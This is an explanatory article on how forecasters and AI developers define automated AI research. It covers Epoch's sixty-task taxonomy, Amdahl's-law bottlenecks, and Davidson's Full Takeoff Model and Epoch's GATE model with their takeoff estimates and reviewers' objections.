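# How takeoff models, scenario forecasts and AI developers define automated AI research

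## The work of building an AI system, and what it means to speed it up

Automated AI research is research and development on AI that AI systems carry out themselves, from writing the training code to choosing the next experiment. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) traces the idea back to Alan Turing in 1951. Forecasters care about it because AI that improves AI could make each advance speed up the next, an outcome they call an intelligence explosion. They also try to estimate the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI would go from some stated level of automation to a much higher one.

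Anyone who makes such a forecast must first draw a boundary between the work AI must do before AI research counts as automated and the work and inputs left out. Economists, scenario writers and AI companies have drawn this boundary in very different places, and the speeds they predict depend on where they draw it.

### Sixty tasks in six groups

Companies such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude) build frontier models, the most capable models of their day, in two broad stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data. In post-training, developers shape the model with examples, feedback and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts at a task. For both stages, developers also run many smaller experiments to test whether a change is worth making at full scale.

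Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides this work into engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, picking the next idea). Two categories are too few for tracking automation. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, gives a finer breakdown. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks in each, which economists use to study automation. Its closest entry to an AI researcher lists tasks so vague that almost any computer work would fit them.

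Epoch's version has more than sixty tasks in six groups. The three researchers based it on the existing literature and brainstorming, and split a task in two whenever AI might plausibly automate the parts at very different times. They divided tasks that call for judgement especially finely, because people disagree most about those. They considered sorting tasks by stage, such as pre-training and post-training, but decided against it because jobs like writing experiment code would appear in every stage.

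Suppose a team suspects that a new post-training recipe would make a model better at long programming jobs. The work passes through Epoch's groups roughly like this:

- Decide: someone weighs the idea against its rivals and gives it people and computing power.
- Design: the team turns a hunch into an experiment plan and an engineering specification.
- Build: engineers write the code and assemble the datasets.
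- Run: the team launches the training run, watches it, and rescues it when something breaks. This group also covers keeping the computing clusters healthy and keeping finished models running for customers.
- Analyze: researchers work out whether the gain is real and what caused it, and they study other people's work.
- Communicate: they report the findings, and colleagues with authority over the main model decide whether the recipe goes in.

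The process then starts again, usually with a slightly different recipe. OpenAI has sorted its own AI agents' work into the same six groups.

Epoch also rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help with lookups or polishing text |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task; a human drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction; a human makes the calls and joins the pieces |
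| 4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, as they acknowledge. Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company gathered about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 records, sorted them into 542 categories and had Claude rate them. By August, Claude worked at level 3 or above on more than 90% of the work and at level 4 on 26%, up from less than 1% at level 4 in February, but it did not reach level 5 on any of the work. Claude's ratings of Claude's work are weak evidence for the exact percentages, but the increase since February is large enough that it would remain even if the ratings contained considerable error.

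The average also hides a lot of variation between tasks. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the team that built the open mathematics model of that name rated its own work on a similar scale. It gave a 4 to running experiments and deploying the model, and a 2 to designing the architecture and the learning algorithm.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that a list like this omits safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. Epoch's researchers themselves raise the deeper worry that the tasks describe how humans do research now. AI systems with other ways of sharing results may never need to write a summary memo, and they may make progress in ways that don't resemble any human workflow.

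### What the list leaves out

Epoch's list covers only labour, but research also needs chips. An AI that could do all sixty-odd tasks would not immediately give its company more chips.

The nearest missing layer is experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to try things out, as opposed to training the final model or serving customers. The next is chip design. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch in 2024 and arrived at six areas of work much like the later list. Owen explicitly left out chip design to keep the question manageable. The third layer is production, meaning the factories and the power supply for data centres. Anthropic concedes that the pace of chip fabrication or the expansion of the electricity grid may be the real constraint on AI progress.

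The outermost layer is the wider economy, which pays for everything else. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), puts revenue growth at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in the first part of 2026. Companies can buy more compute with more revenue, so AI can speed up its own development without doing any research.

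These layers explain why forecasters split progress into two streams, software progress and more compute. Software progress means getting more capable AI from the same computing power, through better algorithms, data and training methods. Effective compute combines the two streams by multiplying the physical compute used in training by the efficiency of the software. If a developer trains with four times the chips, and its methods need half the compute for the same result, effective compute rises eightfold. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast automated research by projecting effective compute five years ahead. Epoch AI objects that nobody has a principled way to say how much effective compute equals a top researcher.

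Several forecasts depend on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results. Owen's interviewees said that high-level planning takes relatively little of their time but is crucial to a project. In 2024, all eight expected the next five years of automation to concentrate on coding and debugging, with hypotheses and analysis left to people. Models have since shown signs of improving at research taste. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had led a working session astray, showed Claude models only what came before, and asked for a next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, the figures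 track improvement between models but don't show that Claude is better than Anthropic's researchers.

### Three speeds that are easy to confuse

Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI help than without it. It gets the most attention partly because it is the easiest to test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that current evaluations of AI on AI research mostly cover software engineering. Even so, nobody measures coding uplift reliably. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was about four times as much output as without AI, which the company also thinks is too high.

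The progress multiplier is how many times faster software progress goes with AI doing research than with humans alone, at fixed compute. It is usually much smaller than the uplift to staff, and Ryan Greenblatt shows why in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), a response to a similar fourfold figure that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Greenblatt starts from a stronger assumption than coding uplift, that AI is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times faster, meetings and thinking included. If experiment compute also rose fourfold, research would go four times faster. But it doesn't rise. Greenblatt's best guess for how the two inputs combine is

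progress multiplier = (staff speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

With staff speed at 4 and compute unchanged at 1, this gives about 2.15.

Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than at an earlier rate, whatever the cause. Greenblatt attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to bigger training runs, and AI researchers speed up only the algorithms. On this estimate, if a company's staff work four times as fast as before, algorithms improve 2.15 times as fast and overall progress is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. Doubling overall progress would require staff to work about 5.3 times as fast.

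The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt calls 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order. Using those values in the same calculation changes the overall figure to about 2.1 or 1.35. Greenblatt also doubted the starting point. In April 2026, Greenblatt's best guess for the real staff speed-up at Anthropic was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone.

Overall acceleration also differs from the other two in that it can rise without any automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. A forecaster who treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as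 the sign of automated research would need a reason to exclude the 2024 speedup.

### The bottleneck formula

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a machine gains from faster processing when part of the job cannot use it. The same arithmetic governs a research project. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI does a share p of the work s times faster. That share now takes p/s. The rest still takes 1 − p. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and the project as a whole goes faster by

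1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a project takes 100 days and 50 of them are spent coding, an AI that codes 30 times faster cuts the coding to about 1.7 days. The other 50 days don't change, so the project takes about 51.7 days, which makes it about 1.9 times faster. An AI that coded instantly would make the project only 2 times faster.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 30 times faster | Instantly |
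|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 23 | 100 |

How good the AI is has little effect on the overall speedup when it does only a small share of the work. Once that share is large, each further slice of work it takes over adds more to the speedup than the one before. Pistillo and colleagues see this as a constant temptation for companies to hand over the last human tasks.

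The work that still needs people is already a bottleneck. Anthropic says human code review became the constraint once Claude was writing most of its code, and describes this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

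One weakness of the formula is that it holds the mix of work fixed, while people change what they do when AI speeds up part of it. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. Nobody would have done this work without AI, so it was never part of the old p. Researchers can also work around a scarce input, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments are worth the compute.

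How far they can do so is disputed, and Greenblatt's equation is more optimistic than Amdahl's formula. If staff work 30 times as fast and compute stays fixed, Greenblatt's equation gives a progress multiplier of about 6.5. Amdahl's formula, with the same 0.55 as p, gives 2.1, and its multiplier cannot exceed 2.2 however fast the staff become. Greenblatt trusts the equation only for increases below about thirtyfold. Nobody has yet run an AI company at such speeds, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

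### What a boundary fixes

How a forecaster defines automated AI research determines when the takeoff starts, and therefore how long it lasts. Suppose AI takes over coding in one year, takes over choosing experiments two years later, and far surpasses every human researcher a year after that. Given this same history, a forecaster who counts from automated coding reports a three-year takeoff, while one who counts from when AI also chooses the experiments reports a one-year takeoff.

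The boundary also determines how much of the work speeds up, which is p in Amdahl's formula. If the boundary includes only coding, the rest of the work limits the overall speedup, and the predicted speed depends heavily on how large the forecaster thinks the rest is. If it includes all of research, human work no longer limits the speedup, and compute becomes the likely constraint.

Finally, the boundary determines which inputs can grow. With compute fixed, a takeoff has to come from better software alone, and whether it speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the boundary includes chip factories and the economy that pays for them, compute grows too, which raises the limit it places on research.

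## The Full Takeoff Model: automation across the whole economy

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines automation almost as broadly as possible, requiring AI to take over all the cognitive work in the world. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated how long the world would have between AI that matters a great deal to the economy and AI that can do all of that work. The calculation also includes chip design, spending on chips and economic growth, because each of them speeds up the others.

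Davidson called the simulation behind the forecast the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's staff wrote the code and ran the simulations. They also built a website, described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where anyone can change the inputs.

### Counting from 20% to 100%

Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them.

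Cognitive tasks are the parts of a job that someone could do remotely or that happen in the brain. They include office work and a plumber's reasoning about what has gone wrong and what to do next, but not turning the wrench.

The model weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. If the people who earn a tenth of all wages spend a tenth of their working time on email, and nobody else spends any, email has a weight of 1%. Fixing the year matters because work gets cheaper once machines do it, so at current prices a task's weight would shrink as AI took it over.

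AI could "readily automate" a task if firms would profit from handing it over, they could reorganize their work to do so within a year, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who now does the task.

Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as driverless cars, and by 50% the economy would already look very different. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, since workers receive about half of the current $100 trillion. Davidson put the AI of 2023 below 1%.

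All of this concerns what AI could do, and actual use would lag behind. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that the world would need about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of tasks to more than 95%, even if the AI reliably did what people wanted.

### One turn of the loop

1. A developer trains the largest model of the day. Davidson breaks the physical part of that run's effective compute into computation per dollar × dollars spent, counts it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and converts the total to the algorithms of 2020.
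2. The effective compute of the largest run determines the share of tasks AI can do. In the central scenario, 10^32 FLOP gives AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. A run of 10^36 FLOP gives artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that does virtually all of them as well as a human professional. The larger figure builds on *Bio Anchors*, a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed for such AI partly by analogy with brains and evolution.
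3. AI takes over a task once a training run has passed the threshold for it and there are enough chips to run AI in place of all the people who do it. Those people move to the tasks AI can't do yet. Chips for running AI are rarely the constraint, so in practice tasks wait for a large enough training run.
4. AI's labour goes into producing goods and services, improving chips and improving software.
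5. World output rises, and spending on chips rises with it. When AI can do about 6% of tasks, investors and governments "wake up" to its potential and put in money and staff faster. The share of the world's chips that goes into the largest training run then roughly triples every year until it reaches a ceiling.
6. Better software, cheaper computation and more money multiply together. The next training run is larger, and the loop starts again.

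How much AI's labour adds at the fourth step depends on three production functions, the formulas economists use to turn inputs into output. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* first gives them in a simple form:

software research effort = L^(1−f) × C^f

hardware research effort = K^0.3 × L^(0.7(1−f)) × C^(0.7f)

world output = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1−f)) × C^(0.5f)

Here f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does, L is the number of people working in that sector, C is the effective compute that runs AI there, and K is physical capital such as machines and buildings. As f rises, the result depends less on people and more on compute. Doubling C raises software research effort by 19% when AI does a quarter of the tasks and by 100% when it does all of them. The same doubling raises world output by at most 41%, because physical capital has half the weight in that formula.

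Research effort then turns into progress at the rate r. Davidson puts r at about 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware, where r counts doublings of computation per dollar. Both values fall as the technology nears its physical limits.

With these numbers, research speeds up before the economy does. Once AI handles about 25% of the tasks in software and hardware research, it contributes more growth there than extra human effort does. For spending on chips, the threshold is about 45%.

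The simulation itself uses a form in which automation raises output less. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, all three formulas are CES (constant elasticity of substitution) functions, which let an economist set how well extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. With Davidson's setting, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x)^3. For half the tasks, that is a factor of 2 to 8.

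The lower figure, Davidson's minimum, is the most that Amdahl's formula allows. In Davidson's model, AI goes on to do far more of the automated work than people ever did, and some of that extra work makes up for the human work that stays scarce. The economists Jones and Tonetti, who fitted their own task model to historical data, put more weight on the scarce work, arguing that slowly improving "weak links" hold back growth.

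Physical capital also limits the gains from automation. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional machines or buildings would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. The chips available to run experiments limit software research in the same way.

### A gap of four orders of magnitude

The gap between 10^32 and 10^36 FLOP is four orders of magnitude. It affects the length of the takeoff more than any other input except the compute that AGI needs. Davidson estimated it by weighing conflicting evidence. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would close the gap, which implies about five orders of magnitude. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points, and extrapolating that relationship far beyond the data suggests a gap of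 only one or two orders of magnitude.

Office work supports the same conclusion. Jobs are usually organized for one person to do all the tasks, which makes it hard to hand a fifth of a job to AI, so AI may do little of the world's work until it can do nearly all of it. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight possible.

If the compute that AGI needs stays the same, a wider gap slows the takeoff but brings AGI forward, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives and starts helping earlier. Davidson found that, with that compute fixed, narrowing the gap enough to shorten the takeoff by two years delays AGI by three years.

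### Two clocks on the same simulation

Davidson's rough arithmetic gives a takeoff of about eight years from rising human investment alone, without help from AI. The simulation includes AI's help and gives about five years with best-guess inputs. Epoch then ran it 10,000 times with inputs picked at random from plausible ranges, and the median takeoff was about three years. The median is shorter partly because, if AGI takes little compute to train, it can't require far more than AI that does 20% of tasks. The typical gap between the two in these runs is therefore only 3.3 orders of magnitude of training compute.

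These figures count tasks across the whole economy. Davidson also reports the takeoff for software and hardware research alone, measured from AI that could do 20% of that work to AI that could do all of it. The table gives both in years, along with Davidson's own estimates after adjusting for what the model leaves out.

| Chance of a shorter takeoff | Simulation, whole economy | Simulation, research only | Davidson, whole economy | Davidson, research only |
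|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

Takeoff is longer when measured for AI research alone than for the whole economy, because Davidson expects research to be easier to automate. The research measure therefore starts earlier, when AI is still giving researchers little help. The economy-wide measure starts when AI can do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks. By then, Davidson expects AI to be able to do 20% to 40% of the tasks in AI research, which would make that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

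The median date for AGI in the 10,000 runs is 2043, ten years earlier than in *Bio Anchors*, although the assumptions about training are the same. A tenth of the runs reach AGI before 2030, and at least a tenth have not reached it by 2100. Another version of the simulation gives 2045, with a takeoff of 3.6 years.

One year before full automation, the model's median doubling time is about ten weeks for software efficiency and eight months for world output. Davidson thinks output would grow more slowly than this, because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to work. Progress this fast can still be smooth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the side of Everest, where any two neighbouring points are at almost the same height but the slope is still dangerously steep.

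### Without better chips or more money

Davidson's rates for a world without AI's help show how much the wide boundary contributes. Software improves at about 31% a year, and worldwide spending on chips grows at about 22%. Effective compute as a whole grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves roughly 39% a year for better chips. (These are continuous growth rates, so they add.) There is also a one-off tenfold gain from putting a larger share of the world's chips into the largest training run. Taking inputs away from this sum, and keeping the gap at four orders, gives:

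| What keeps growing | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|
| Software, chips and spending | 8 |
| Software and spending | 13 |
| Software and chips | 13 |
| Software only | 30 |

This rough arithmetic leaves out some of the simulation's frictions and, more importantly, AI's own research. In the simulation's central scenario, switching off AI's contribution lengthens the economy-wide takeoff from 5 years to 14 and the research takeoff from 5.5 years to 12.5.

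If AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, progress still speeds up when r is above 1, because each doubling of cumulative research then more than doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. Davidson estimates r at 1.25, though from shaky data, and later built separate models of this software-only case. So freezing hardware and spending makes the early part of the takeoff much slower, while people still do most of the work, but does not rule out a fast finish.

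### Objections

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer thought there was a good chance of a much faster takeoff than Davidson forecast, because a model like his cannot represent sudden advances in method. If the model did apply, the reviewer expected a slower takeoff than Davidson did.

The argument for a slower takeoff is that Davidson may have underestimated the gap between the paid task that is easiest for AI and the one that is hardest. He based his estimate partly on how much extra compute takes a system from weak to strong in a single field such as Go. But AI has passed the best humans in some fields before doing anything useful in others, so the range within one field is poor evidence about the range across fields. Several of the other estimates he used are lower bounds, and the reviewer complained that he seemed to average them when he should have used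 the largest.

Davidson acknowledges that comparisons with brains and with Go understate the gap between the training compute needed to automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. He argues that the difficulty of automating only part of a job lowers the estimate again. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the size of this effect, so his estimate of four orders of magnitude is a judgement call.

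The thresholds for the other shares of tasks raise a separate problem, since Davidson derives all of them from the gap. In orders of magnitude, the 1% mark lies half as far below the 20% mark as the 100% mark lies above it. If someone raises their estimate for the hardest tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP, having learned nothing new about the 20% mark, the 1% mark drops from 10^30 to about 10^28.5 FLOP. The easiest tasks then need about 30 times less compute just because the hardest need more, and the wake-up in investment comes sooner.

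Davidson's best guess was that the lower distance is at least as large as the upper one. But Davidson halved the lower distance because some scenarios would otherwise imply that existing AI could already do far more than 1% of the world's cognitive work, which was inconsistent with AI revenues at the time.

The reviewer also disliked that the model treats software as a fixed multiplier on compute. Transformers, the design behind current language models, beat the older LSTM networks by a margin that grows with the size of the training run. If that pattern held from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, a fixed multiplier would understate the gain from switching to transformers by a factor of about 150.

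The reviewer also would not have been shocked if a new technique like chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, had taken AI the rest of the way within a few years. Davidson gave only about a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Reasoning models have since arrived, at about the time Epoch's capabilities index began rising nearly twice as fast. This somewhat supports the reviewer's view, though the speedup is well short of a ten-year jump.

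The reviewer noted that the version under review ignored the possibility of giving a smaller model much more time to think, which can substitute for a larger training run. Davidson includes this possibility in his published summary and estimates that it brings the best-guess AGI date forward by about five years.

Davidson and the reviewer differ more over delays. The reviewer wanted the model to include the time firms need to start using AI. Davidson expects short delays in AI research and chip production, which have fewer regulations and no wary customers. He corrected the final estimates by hand, which makes takeoffs about 30% longer in general. A separate correction, mostly for sudden jumps in capability, adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year.

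The Full Takeoff Model leaves out training data, so the real takeoff will be slower than it predicts if good data is slow to collect. Davidson also assumes how investment grows after the wake-up rather than deriving it from anyone's incentives, a gap that Epoch's later GATE model tries to fill.

The reviewer also asked for a test, such as starting the model in 2012 and seeing whether it reproduces the next ten years. Without one, people have argued about the inputs. Kannegieter posted five arguments for later dates, with Davidson's encouragement. More recent revisions have given earlier dates. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, said that updated inputs move the model's AGI date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

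Davidson's results already showed that the date is sensitive to how much compute AGI is assumed to need. In an alternative set of runs, where the median requirement was about 10^31 FLOP, 100,000 times less than in the main set, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034. The takeoff shortened by much less, from 2.9 years to 1.7 for the whole economy and from 4.3 to 3.7 for research alone.

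## Epoch's GATE model: AI progress inside a model of the economy

GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, has no milestone called automated AI research. Its only landmark is the point at which AI could do every task in the economy, including the manual work that Davidson left out. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper by Ege Erdil and colleagues, combines a compute-based forecast of AI development with a standard economic theory of growth. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment, whereas Davidson's assumes it.

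In GATE, an imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, runs the world economy. Every year the planner divides world output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner picks the division that gives a typical household the best stream of consumption over the long run. By default, the planner foresees exactly how AI will develop.

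### From spending to automated tasks

Spending on chips adds to the world's stock of compute, while spending on research makes new chips cheaper or software more efficient. The planner then splits the resulting effective compute between training AI and running it.

Training determines which tasks AI can do. Erdil and colleagues order all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest to automate, without identifying individual tasks. AI can do about 10% of them at the start of 2025. The share starts to rise when the largest training run uses about 10^30.5 FLOP of effective compute, and it reaches 100% at 10^36.5, a figure Epoch AI took from *Bio Anchors*. Between those points, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points. The range spans six orders of magnitude, compared with four in Davidson's best guess.

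AI can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each task. With the default settings, using up to 100,000 times more compute on a task has the same effect as a training run about 300 times larger. A run of 10^34 FLOP is therefore enough to make every task possible, although the hardest tasks are then very expensive to automate.

The compute left for running AI is modeled as "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the compute the planner assigns to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. Human workers, digital workers and ordinary capital together produce world output, and some of that output pays for the next year's chips and research.

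### Whether AI does the research

Two equations govern technical progress:

growth rate of H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × (spending on hardware research)^(λ_H)

growth rate of S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × (spending on software research)^(λ_S)

H is how much computation a dollar's worth of chips performs in a year, and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. The constants θ make the equations match the starting rates of progress, 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software.

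The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when research spending rises. Its default value is 0.14 in both equations, so doubling a research budget speeds up progress by only 10%, and multiplying it by a hundred doesn't quite double the speed. Epoch started from 0.4, an estimate of how progress on the chess program Stockfish responded to more research labour, and multiplied it by 0.35 because labour increases less than proportionally with spending.

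The exponent φ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. Dividing λ by φ gives r, counted here per doubling of research money. Epoch has published two sets of values for r. The exponents in *GATE* imply about 0.44 for software and 1.8 for hardware, while the Epoch AI documentation lists 1.25 and 5.2, with the same λ. The lower pair seems to come from calculating φ with λ still at 0.4, before the adjustment for what money can buy. With the lower software value, the software budget has to grow nearly three times as fast to sustain the same rate of progress.

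Both growth rates also shrink towards zero as the technology approaches a ceiling. By default, software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was in 2025. When it is 100 times as efficient, which is halfway to that ceiling in orders of magnitude, it improves at half the rate the equation would otherwise give.

GATE's two research equations contain no tasks, researchers or AI workers, only money. The tasks that AI takes over in GATE are the ones that produce world output. GATE has no experiment compute either, since the planner can use compute only for training AI and running digital workers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes GATE as handling research the way Davidson's model does, with AI taking over research task by task and experiment compute as a further input. That description is right about Davidson's model but wrong about GATE.

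Erdil and colleagues count dollars so that they don't have to track human and AI researchers separately. They suggest that anyone who expects people to remain a bottleneck in research should lower λ.

The model's three optional add-ons don't give AI a role in research either. One reduces the returns to research spending, to represent companies that can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes investors unsure whether AI will ever automate everything. The third stops workers from moving to a new task when AI takes over their old one.

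AI still contributes to research indirectly, by producing some of the output that pays for it. In effect, GATE produces research in the same way as everything else, so AI takes over research exactly as fast as it takes over the whole economy. A system that could do all the work of an AI company but nothing else would have no special effect on AI progress in GATE, whereas in Davidson's model it would transform that progress. A user can raise λ to represent a world where research is easier to buy, but λ then stays at that value for the whole simulation, so it can't rise when AI learns to do research.

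### What slows the loop

The feedback in GATE therefore has to pass through the whole economy, and chips are one source of delay. Factories take years to build, so GATE makes rapid expansion expensive. With the default settings, buying chips at a rate that adds 50% to the world's stock in a year costs 3.75 times what the same chips would cost without this penalty. The multiple rises to 10 for adding 100% and 39 for adding 200%. About 30% of the chip stock also wears out every year. Ordinary capital has a similar but milder penalty for rapid expansion.

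Software escapes most of this delay. A better algorithm improves every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only with new purchases.

The other delay comes from the tasks AI can't do yet. GATE combines tasks so that a shortage of one limits the value of all the others, and the parameter ρ sets how strongly. The table shows how far output could rise at the default value of ρ if the automated tasks had unlimited AI labour and ordinary capital stayed fixed. Each figure is a multiple of output in an economy without automation.

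| Share of tasks automated | Workers can't switch tasks | Workers switch freely |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 45 |

The middle column happens to match Amdahl's formula exactly. By default, GATE assumes the right-hand column, where workers displaced by AI immediately move to the remaining work. Erdil and colleagues recognize that neither extreme is realistic.

These delays, along with the low value of λ, make a fast takeoff from software alone practically impossible in GATE. Under the software equation, a hundredfold rise in software efficiency in one year would require annual research spending of about $3,500 trillion, roughly 30 times world output in 2024, even without the ceiling or the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument: software gains of several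 orders of magnitude in a year would require the entire economy to grow by about 1,000% a year. GATE therefore cannot produce the intelligence explosion of popular accounts, in which AI improves rapidly without much change in the economy.

### A quarter of world output

With the default settings, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Epoch estimates that major AI companies spent about $200 billion on compute in 2024. Potlogea and Ho attribute the planner's high investment to the value of automating labor. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and a planner who knows that AI will eventually do all of their work will invest heavily to make that happen sooner.

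World output in this simulation grows by 23% in 2027, a prediction that Potlogea and Ho think is extremely unlikely. Growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. This is less surprising given that the table's limit for 30% automation is an 80% rise in output, which takes growth of 16% to 22% a year if spread over three or four years. Explosive growth, which economists in this debate define as more than 30% a year, requires AI to automate around 50% to 70% of tasks.

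Potlogea and Ho then switched on all three add-ons. To model the investors' doubts, they assumed a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the twentieth century, when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. The first year's investment was harder to bring down to a realistic level. Reducing the returns to research barely changed it, and adding the investors' doubts lowered it only to about 15% of world output.

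With GATE's median parameters, the AI Futures Project dates artificial general intelligence to 2034. In GATE, this means the year AI becomes capable of every task, though the economy might not yet have enough chips to automate them all. In this simulation, the world starts investing trillions of dollars a year in 2025. Actual spending has been far lower, so the same parameters with real budgets would give a later date.

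Epoch AI warns against reading any of these numbers as its forecasts, and its launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), recommends treating the results as a qualitative picture. One reason is that the model lets software replace people at manual work without robots, which makes full automation come too early. GATE also holds the productivity of the rest of the economy constant, so AI never invents a better drug or a cheaper building material. This omission biases the results in the opposite direction. Letting AI do that kind of research can make growth accelerate without limit, and the planner's calculation breaks down when future consumption is infinite.

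### Two reviewers

Epoch AI published a review by the economist Ben Golub alongside GATE. Golub thought the model could appear in a leading economics journal and particularly admired its distinction between software advances, which improve every chip, and hardware advances, which improve only new ones. As far as Golub knew, nobody had built this distinction into a model of the whole economy before.

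Golub objected to the idea that AI turns labour into something the economy can accumulate. In Golub's view, the economy accumulates algorithms and chips, and a digital worker is only a program that someone runs when there is work to do. This dispute is mostly about words, since changing the label would not change the equations.

The objection to a fixed ρ matters more. AI that now helps experienced staff by doing their routine work might later supervise or replace them, which would change how human and machine labour combine during the period GATE covers. Potlogea and Ho found that growth usually still accelerates greatly under much stricter bottlenecks, but they tested different fixed values of ρ, so their result doesn't show what would happen if ρ changed over time.

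Golub also wanted to see how taxes and subsidies would change the results. The R&D add-on covers part of this by making research less rewarding. But Golub doubted that companies necessarily do too little AI research, because they also ignore the risks it creates for others.

Greenblatt, who forecasts AI takeoff and also reviewed GATE for Epoch, was much less satisfied. After about three hours with the paper, Greenblatt still couldn't tell how it accounted for AI speeding up research. The difficulty arises because AI affects research in GATE's equations only through the money available for it. Greenblatt also noticed that the model leaves out compute for experiments, and believed that AI companies were using more compute for research than for either training or useful work.

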